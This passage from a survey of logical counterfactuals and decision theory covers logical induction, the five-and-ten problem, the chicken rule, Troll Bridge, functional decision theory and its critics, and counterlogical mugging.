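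The method can also be applied outside mathematics, since it needs only some basic claims that can be true or false and a process that reveals facts about them. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a market could trade in the pixels of a webcam image alongside sentences of arithmetic. A similar market could trade in the observations of Mercury and what relativity implies about them. Einstein's calculation could then change the price of relativity without any new observation, as a solution to the dynamic problem requires. But physicists don't have a long sequence of theories like relativity whose truth a deductive process later reveals, so the example of the conjectures doesn't show how large the change should be.

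The market also limits the credit a new theory gets for old evidence. Trader number k joins on day k and gets no credit for profits it would have made earlier. It can use old data to choose its bets, but it earns nothing just by fitting that data, because known facts already sell for about $1. This protects the market from someone like Dr. Bad, whose theory was a list of past observations. The rule resembles Sterkenburg and de Heide's neutral treatment of the past, under which Mercury's orbit gave relativity no initial advantage.

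Garrabrant and colleagues think a strong solution should explain how an algorithm can use old data and also how it can generate new scientific theories. They concede that logical induction has much less to offer on the second question. Its traders come from a list of every efficient program, so it finds new ideas by brute force. Einstein's hard work was in inventing relativity, and the algorithm does nothing comparable.

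This demand is arguably too strong. Glymour asked how a known fact can support a theory, which is a separate question from how anyone thought of the theory. But the static version of his question also remains open. Once a fact E has a price of $1, supposing E doesn't change a theory's price. If E is a theorem, Christensen's measure also needs the theory's price on the supposition that E is false, and nothing guarantees that conditional price.

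One could instead use a market with weaker axioms that don't settle E. Both suppositions would then be consistent with the axioms, and the theorem about conditional prices would apply to them. But a market with no axioms of arithmetic leaves open far more than the number of primes below 1,000. One would have to decide which parts of arithmetic to restore before asking about E, much as Howson had to decide which beliefs should remain after deleting the evidence.

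### Separate prices for impossible suppositions

Alex Appel's *Counterfactual Induction* starts from the observation that traders can change a conditional price very cheaply when the supposition has a low probability. Appel also thinks the ratio formula gets the order of human reasoning wrong. To judge how a shock to Estonia's lumber supply would affect pencil prices, people imagine the shock and then ask what happens to pencil prices, rather than estimating the probability of the shock and a price change together and dividing by the probability of the shock.

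Appel therefore takes conditional prices as basic and derives the probability of a conjunction from them, as Hájek had recommended for conditional probabilities. For a refuted supposition, this avoids dividing one vanishing price by another, but the market still needs a criterion for good conditional prices.

Appel's answer uses the length of proofs. An early proposal was that B is a counterfactual consequence of A if there is a short proof that A implies B. *Counterfactual Induction* builds a version of logical induction around this idea, so that impossible suppositions have well-defined answers. Fermat's last theorem shows why proof length might help. Suppose, with invented lengths, that a formal version of Ribet's proof takes 1,000 lines and one of Wiles's takes 3,000:

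| What follows if Fermat's last theorem is false | Proofs used | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A non-modular curve exists | Ribet's | 1,000 |
| Every relevant curve is modular | Wiles's | 3,000 |
| 1 = 2 | Both | 4,000 |

A reasoner who considers only proofs of up to 2,000 lines gets the familiar answer without a contradiction. Popper functions and impossible worlds also allowed this answer, but gave no reason to keep Ribet's result and set aside Wiles's. Proof length gives one without requiring the reasoner to remember what she believed in 1993.

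The reason may not always be a good one. If someone found a 500-line proof of Wiles's result, a reasoner with a limit of 800 lines would conclude that every relevant curve would still be modular if Fermat's last theorem were false. Yet a shorter proof doesn't seem to change what the theorem is connected to. The length of a proof also depends on the axioms and notation, as the length of a program depends on the programming language. And if the limit keeps rising, the reasoner can derive 1 = 2 once it reaches 4,000 lines.

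Appel's construction also can't handle a supposition that the logic of "and", "or" and "not" refutes by itself, such as "the theorem is both true and false", though it can handle one that takes further mathematics to refute. Popper functions have roughly the same limit for a mathematician who requires her possibilities to obey only that logic.

*Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* also uses separate prices, but to represent a separate set of beliefs for each possible action. (Garrabrant inductors are logical inductors under another name.) The traders receive the action as an input. A program choosing between actions can then compare their expected results without dividing by the probability that it will take each one.

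The traders earn rewards for predicting what would be true if the program took each action. This avoids the problem of bets that never count, but only if predictions about actions the program doesn't take can be scored. A calculation can settle a bet on the next digit of pi, but someone has to decide what the correct answer is before scoring a prediction about an action that never happens, or about what would be true if Fermat's last theorem had a counterexample.

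## Suppositions about one's own choice

Anyone who chooses between two actions has to predict the result of the one she won't take. People do this easily, perhaps because they don't know what they will choose until they have chosen. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein explain why it is puzzling how a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, could do this.

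Suppose such a program can take ten actions and will output the third. Its output is a mathematical fact about its code, just as it is a mathematical fact that 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,336. Anyone with the code and enough time can prove that the program outputs the third action and no other. To compare all ten, the program has to consider what would happen if it took each of them, and nine of those suppositions contradict a theorem. A mathematician can avoid asking what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, but a program that knows its own code faces counterpossible questions every time it deliberates.

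One could reply that no real machine is perfectly deterministic, so every action has some small probability. The conditional credence then exists, but it reflects what would cause the action as well as the action's effects. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action, and will take the best one only if cosmic rays disturb its circuits. Supposing that it takes the best action, the agent should conclude that cosmic rays have damaged it and that it would pay a lot for a reset. It may therefore judge the best action to be worse than the poor one.

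### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and keeps whichever it takes. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Garrabrant, uses this very easy decision to show how a program can go wrong without making any false step. Let A be the amount the program takes and U the amount it ends up with. The program works like this:

1. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic of sentences of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", and stops after a fixed time.
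2. If it has found such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5.
3. Otherwise it takes the $10.

If its search is long enough, this seemingly safe program takes the $5. This happens because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic about claims of the form "if S has a proof in Peano arithmetic, then S is true". According to the theorem, if Peano arithmetic can prove such a claim, it can also prove S itself. This may be surprising, since the claim only means that a proof of S in Peano arithmetic can be trusted.

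Let S be "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". The argument is:

1. Suppose S has a proof that the program can find.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the program takes the $5.
3. So A = 5 and U = 5, and the first half of S is true.
4. A is not 10, so the second half is true as well, because in classical logic "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true. Peano arithmetic can carry out steps 1 to 4, because they use only facts about the program's code.
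6. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof. The program finds it and takes the $5.

Peano arithmetic also proves that if A = 10 then U = 10. The two claims about the $10 don't conflict, because the program doesn't take it. Every conditional about the untaken action is true, as vacuists hold for all counterpossibles, so none of them is a reason to avoid it. *Embedded Agency* calls this the problem of spurious counterfactuals. Because of the proof, the program treats the $10 as the worse choice, so it never takes it and never gets evidence that it was good.

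*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a post on the website LessWrong, disputes step 2 because "the agent proves S" can mean either that a proof exists or that a particular search finds one. Step 2 clearly holds for a program written to look for S alone, but such a program doesn't compare payoffs and could never take the $10. This is a good objection to versions in which the program acts on the first comparison it proves, because the short, legitimate proof about the $10 might come first. It doesn't apply to the program above, since any proof with x greater than y leads to the $5. The argument does need a version of Löb's theorem for searches with a time limit, and Andrew Critch published one in 2016.

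Making the program less certain of its situation doesn't reliably help either. *Embedded Agency* notes that an agent 95% certain it faces the five-and-ten problem can often go through the same argument for the case in which it does.

### Acting against the proof

The usual remedy is to add the "chicken rule" at the start of the program. Under this rule, if the agent finds a proof that it won't take some action, it takes that action at once. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes the rule as a willingness to defy any proof about one's own action.

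The rule blocks step 2. If the program could find a proof that it takes the $5, it could also prove that it doesn't take the $10, and the rule would make it take the $10. So as long as Peano arithmetic is consistent, the program can't find a proof that rules out either action before it acts, and a false condition no longer makes every claim about the $10 true.

Soares and Fallenstein describe an algorithm that gets the same protection without a separate rule. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to one of them. With the two notes, it first looks for an action that provably brings $10. If Peano arithmetic proved that the algorithm won't take some action, it would also prove that this action brings $10, since anything follows from a false condition. The algorithm would then take that action, contradicting the proof that it won't.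 If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it therefore can't prove that the algorithm won't take an action, so the algorithm finds the proof that taking the $10 note brings $10 and takes that note.

This works only when the algorithm reasons about itself. Suppose someone uses it to find the best action for a program whose options are High, Medium and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, but whose code always outputs Low. Peano arithmetic proves that the program doesn't output Medium, and therefore that if it outputs Medium, it gets 3. The algorithm may then recommend Medium, although High is better. The algorithm also needs an oracle that determines whether a proof exists, and it can't weigh risks, because it considers only outcomes it can prove.

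### Troll Bridge

Demski's post *Troll Bridge* presents a problem, mostly the work of Sam Eisenstat, in which the chicken rule and similar rules do harm. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who blows it up if the agent crosses for a "dumb" reason. In the first version, "dumb" means that the agent's logic, Peano arithmetic, is inconsistent.

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| The agent crosses and the bridge holds | +10 |
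| The agent crosses and the troll blows up the bridge | −10 |
| The agent doesn't cross | 0 |

Nearly all mathematicians think Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the agent should apparently cross and collect 10. Suppose it looks for provable payoffs and takes the action with the highest one. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose that I cross, and that Peano arithmetic proves that crossing brings −10.
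2. I cross only if I have proved that crossing brings at least 0, since I can prove that staying brings 0.
3. Peano arithmetic has then proved two different payoffs for something I actually do, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if Peano arithmetic proves that crossing brings −10, crossing does bring −10. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves it.

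The agent doesn't cross the bridge. Demski doesn't object to that decision, because Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency and this agent acts only on proofs. But the agent seems wrong to be certain that the bridge would have blown up, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

Demski argues that an agent that weighs probabilities makes a plainer mistake. Suppose it maximizes expected payoff but follows a chicken rule for credences, taking any action to which it gives credence 0. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. If the agent could prove that crossing brings −10, it would never cross for the payoff, so any crossing would be due to the rule and the troll would blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this into a proof that crossing brings −10. The agent would stay put even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001,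 because it treats the explosion as certain if it crosses and never weighs that loss against the 10 it could gain.

| Kind of reasoner | When the troll blows up the bridge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on the best provable payoff | It crosses and its logic is inconsistent | Doesn't cross |
| Maximizes expected payoff, with a chicken rule | It crosses because of the rule | Doesn't cross |
| Also tries actions at random | It crosses at random, or its logic is inconsistent | Doesn't choose to cross |
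| Uses a logical inductor and tries actions at random | The same | Can cross for a long time, then stops |
| Learns from rewards without using logic | It crosses at random | Can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic |

In the fourth row, which is the strangest, the agent might collect 10 many times, then find the proof and never choose to cross again. Demski omits the proof for this case, so that result is less secure than the others. The last row is why he considers Troll Bridge a problem for agents that reason logically. A reward learner may avoid the bridge after some bad experiences, but that is a sensible response to what it has seen.

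A commenter on the post thinks the agent's reasoning is sane, because if crossing would mean that the agent had lost its mind, it had better not cross. Demski replies with an example from chess. A player considering an unusual move should work out what it does on the board. If she instead assumes that only a mad player would make the move and would then go on to lose, she will reject good moves just because she doesn't usually make them. This seems right about how to judge a move, but it doesn't settle what the agent should assume about its logic when it imagines crossing. The chicken rule fixes the five-and-ten problem but leads to Troll Bridge, and Demski suggests that avoiding both may require a full account of logical counterfactuals.

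### Trying every action now and then

An agent that explores at random can learn from experience instead of relying on proofs. If it takes each note at least 1% of the time, it will see that the $10 note is worth more, and its conditional credences will never require dividing by 0. The obvious drawback is that some actions are disastrous even if taken only once.

A less obvious problem is that taking an action at random can have different results from choosing it. Suppose the agent also receives $100 times a predictor's credence that it will take the $5. The predictor knows how often the agent explores, but not when.

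| What the agent usually takes | From the note | From the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $5 note, 99% of the time | about $5 | $99 | about $104 |
| The $10 note, 99% of the time | about $10 | $1 | about $11 |

On any given day the predictor's credence is already fixed, so a random switch to the $10 note gains the agent $5 and loses nothing. The agent learns from these switches that the $10 is better, settles on it, and gets about $11 a day when it could have had $104. It never observed what happens when it reliably takes the $5, which was the policy it needed to evaluate. Some decision theorists would still say that it chose correctly and was unlucky to face this predictor.

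### Learned prices and learned promises

A logical inductor assigns conditional probabilities to the outcomes of each action, so an agent could use them to choose the action with the highest expected payoff. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) report Garrabrant's finding that this approach fails because of the difficulty with counterfactual claims.

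In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between $5 and $10. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's money and makes two conditional bets each day, which set the expected payoff at $5 for taking the $5 and at $0 for taking the $10. The agent therefore takes the $5. The first bet was accurate, and the second is called off because the agent didn't take the $10. The trader has lost nothing and can make the same bets the next day, so the agent can go on taking the $5 forever while the market still meets the logical induction criterion. Requiring prices to respect everything the market has proved would fix this example, because the payoff follows easily from the action. But it wouldn't help with the decisions the market was meant for, whose consequences it can only estimate from experience.

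Oesterheld and colleagues avoid assigning payoffs to untaken actions at all. Their agent faces a long series of decisions and observes only the reward for what it does. It considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The agent also estimates its own reward each time, and has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
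- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short, in total, of what the hypothesis promised.

Let the $5 be worth 0.5 and the $10 be worth 1. The agent gets 1 every time it tests the hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1", so it can reject that hypothesis only finitely often. After that, its estimate has to be 1. Since its estimates can't stay above its rewards, it has to take the $10 nearly all the time.

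They prove that such agents exist by running an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to what it can afford. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that predicts a reward of 1 for taking the $5 loses 0.5 every time it wins, and eventually can't afford to win. A hypothesis that predicts no reward for taking the $10 can't keep the agent from taking it, as the rich trader did, because such a low bid never wins. Small allowances let losing hypotheses bid again, so a run of bad luck doesn't exclude a good one forever.

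The method also handles a problem that logically omniscient reasoners can't. One option pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew both payoffs would always want the option it wasn't going to take, which is a contradiction. The auction agent learns to take the 0.5, because nobody ever collects the 1.

All these guarantees hold only in the long run. They don't cover someone's first decision or one she faces only once. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could tell a limited reasoner how best to use her computing time on every problem. The agent still needs to test hypotheses, so it may have to keep trying some bad actions forever, though more and more rarely. Troll Bridge could also remain a problem for it if the troll counted testing a hypothesis as a dumb reason to cross.

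### Functional decision theory

Another approach keeps the impossible suppositions and tries to specify which ones to use. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) starts from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take it alone, and otherwise left it empty.

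Three theories disagree about what to suppose:

| Theory | What the agent imagines changing | Opaque box only | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | What it learns about itself | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Causal | Its physical act, with the boxes fixed | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Functional | The output of its decision procedure | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Here p is the probability that the million is already there, and causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes whatever its value. A functional decision theorist treats her choice as the output of a mathematical function. The predictor computed the same function, just as two calculators far apart can compute the same sum. If the function's output had been different, the prediction would have been different too.

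Functional and evidential decision theory differ in how they treat mere correlations. In the smoking lesion problem, a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. The standard evidential theorist doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, while the functional theorist smokes, because the lesion doesn't compute her decision.

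A function that outputs "take one box" for a given input does so in every possible world, so supposing that it outputs "take both" is a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory is that there is no satisfactory account of such suppositions. Ideally they would have an operation that takes any false mathematical sentence and shows what would be different if it were true. They don't know how to define one, so they assume that the agent already has a diagram of what depends on what, including which physical events depend on which functions. They think that how to construct this diagram is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

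Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a technical difficulty, because mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, though it may well be true. But nobody has proved that conjecture, so an ordinary conditional credence is enough for it, as it was for Fermat's last theorem before Wiles proved it. An agent that has worked out its own output is like a mathematician after Wiles's proof. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent is nearly in that position, because she is almost certain that she will take one box while she considers taking both. Their better point is that she needs to know only how other people's predictions would change, and doesn't need a general theory of impossible suppositions.

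She could instead suppose that she is a different program. In *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, the agent considers, for each action, a copy of itself altered to take that action on this one occasion. This supposition is possible, and the copy that takes $10 gets $10. In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor examined the original agent. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar proposal because the agent would also have to imagine the predictor predicting the altered program, which again means imagining that the original program had a different output.

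### Critics and replies

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, published his objections in 2018. In one of his cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, his father would probably not have had him, and he prefers a miserable life to never existing. So the theory recommends that he have children, even though he exists whatever he decides.

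William MacAskill added another case in 2019. A person must take one of two boxes. The left box is free but contains a bomb that will kill her, and the right box costs $100. A predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in the left box because he predicted that she would take the right one. According to functional decision theory, she should take the left box even though it contains the bomb, because people who would do so almost never find a bomb there.

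In both cases, Schwarz and MacAskill ask what is best for someone in the situation she is actually in, while Yudkowsky and Soares ask which output of her decision procedure does best overall. Yudkowsky and Soares apply their standard to blackmail. A blackmailer demands $1,000 and will otherwise release information that will cost the victim $1,000,000, but she sends the demand only if she predicts that the victim will pay. If she mistakenly targets 0.09% of the people who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000. The functional theorist therefore refuses even after she receives the demand, when refusing means losing $1,000,000. She would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%.

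The average is a good reason to want to be someone who refuses, but it is less clearly a reason to refuse after the letter has arrived. The critics can accept that it is the first kind of reason and deny that it is the second. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it would be strange if people wanted to stop using the correct theory of rational choice. They also limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. Schwarz's case may not qualify, since the son's existence depends on his father's choice, but MacAskill's case is harder to exclude.

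MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about which function a physical thing computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two machines compute different functions if the sign means the same thing in both places, but the same function in different notation if the sign has the opposite meaning there. How someone reads a predictor's notes could then affect what the agent should suppose about the predictor. Soares and Fallenstein had raised related difficulties themselves. A copy of an agent's program might be written in another programming language, and an opponent might match the agent's choice only 80% of the time.

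Causal decision theorists can say that they avoid the whole problem, because they suppose only that a physical event goes differently, and a machine can fail to do what its program requires without any failure of logic. That is an advantage, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this way of supposing leads to bad decisions. In one example, Death can predict perfectly whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will meet him there. When the causal theorist imagines changing cities, he imagines Death staying put. He therefore acts as if he already had at least an even chance of survival, and won't pay $1 for a truly random coin that would actually give him an even chance. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that both theories use impossible scenarios and that theirs are more useful. But an accurate predictor making a mistake is easier to describe than a function giving the wrong output,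 which leaves open how much other mathematics has to change.

Evidential decision theorists need only conditional credences, which work well while the agent is unsure what it will do. If the agent becomes certain of its action, the ratio formula gives 0/0 for every other action. Demski has argued that evidential theory nevertheless gives the right answers. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he claims he can make a Dutch book against any agent whose expectations about "what would happen if I did this" differ from its expectations conditional on doing it. But he still considers Troll Bridge a serious worry, because evidential agents do silly things there. Oesterheld and colleagues, whose agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem, say they know of no formal account of how to assign the conditional probabilities such problems require.

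### Paying for the wrong digit

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment about whether an agent should keep giving weight to a possibility after learning that it is false. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she pays the agent $10,000 only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and she asks for the $100.

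Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses the best policy without first updating on what it has observed, so it pays. An agent that conditionalizes on tails expects only to lose $100 by paying.

*UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* calls the logical version counterlogical mugging. It replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. Suppose the predictor uses a remote digit of pi, with even for heads and odd for tails, and the agent calculates that the digit is odd. Paying now makes sense only if the agent still gives weight to the refuted sentence that the digit is even.

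The case for paying is that nothing relevant has changed. Before the calculation, the agent gave even and odd a credence of 1/2 each, the policy of paying was worth $4,950, and the agent would have bound itself to pay. If it then refuses, its earlier self would want to change how it makes decisions. Soares and Fallenstein point out more generally that an agent choosing policies can always imitate one that updates, but not the other way round. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents will preserve their own properties over time. Löb's theorem had obstructed earlier work on agents that must prove their actions meet some standard. The paper sketches positive results for agents that maximize expected utility, including several versions of updateless decision theory.

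The case against paying is that an odd digit, unlike the result of a coin toss, could not have been different, so no possible world contains the $10,000 that this payment was supposed to secure. It is also unclear how much mathematics the agent should pretend not to know. If it sets aside a calculation it finished a minute ago, someone could ask it to set aside the fact that 7 is prime, which it also had to work out at some point. A faster agent would have known the digit from the start and would never have valued the policy at $4,950.

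Whether paying is a good policy depends on how the predictor chose the digit. If she calculated it first and makes offers only on odd digits, an agent that pays loses $100 each time. If she makes a thousand offers on digits chosen without regard to whether they are even, about half will be even, and an agent that pays will gain about $4,950 per offer on average. The case for paying in that series doesn't need an impossible supposition, because the agent actually collects on the even digits. If there is only one offer and its digit is odd, the agent never collects, so an agent that pays has to care about what would have happened if that digit had been even.

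The agent then needs credences from before the calculation. A Bayesian who has only seen how a coin landed can go back to her prior, or to an ur-prior. A logical inductor has no such prior, only prices from earlier days, and early prices may be badly wrong about the digit, the predictor and much else. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* considers storing an earlier day's beliefs as an algorithm that can answer questions from the agent's future self. The uncertainty of its answers depends on how long it may run. If the time allowed grows only with the length of n when written out, the algorithm's credence that the nth digit is even will probably stay near 1/2 for large n, and the agent pays. If the time grows in proportion to n, the algorithm may be able to calculate the digit, and the agent then has no reason to pay.
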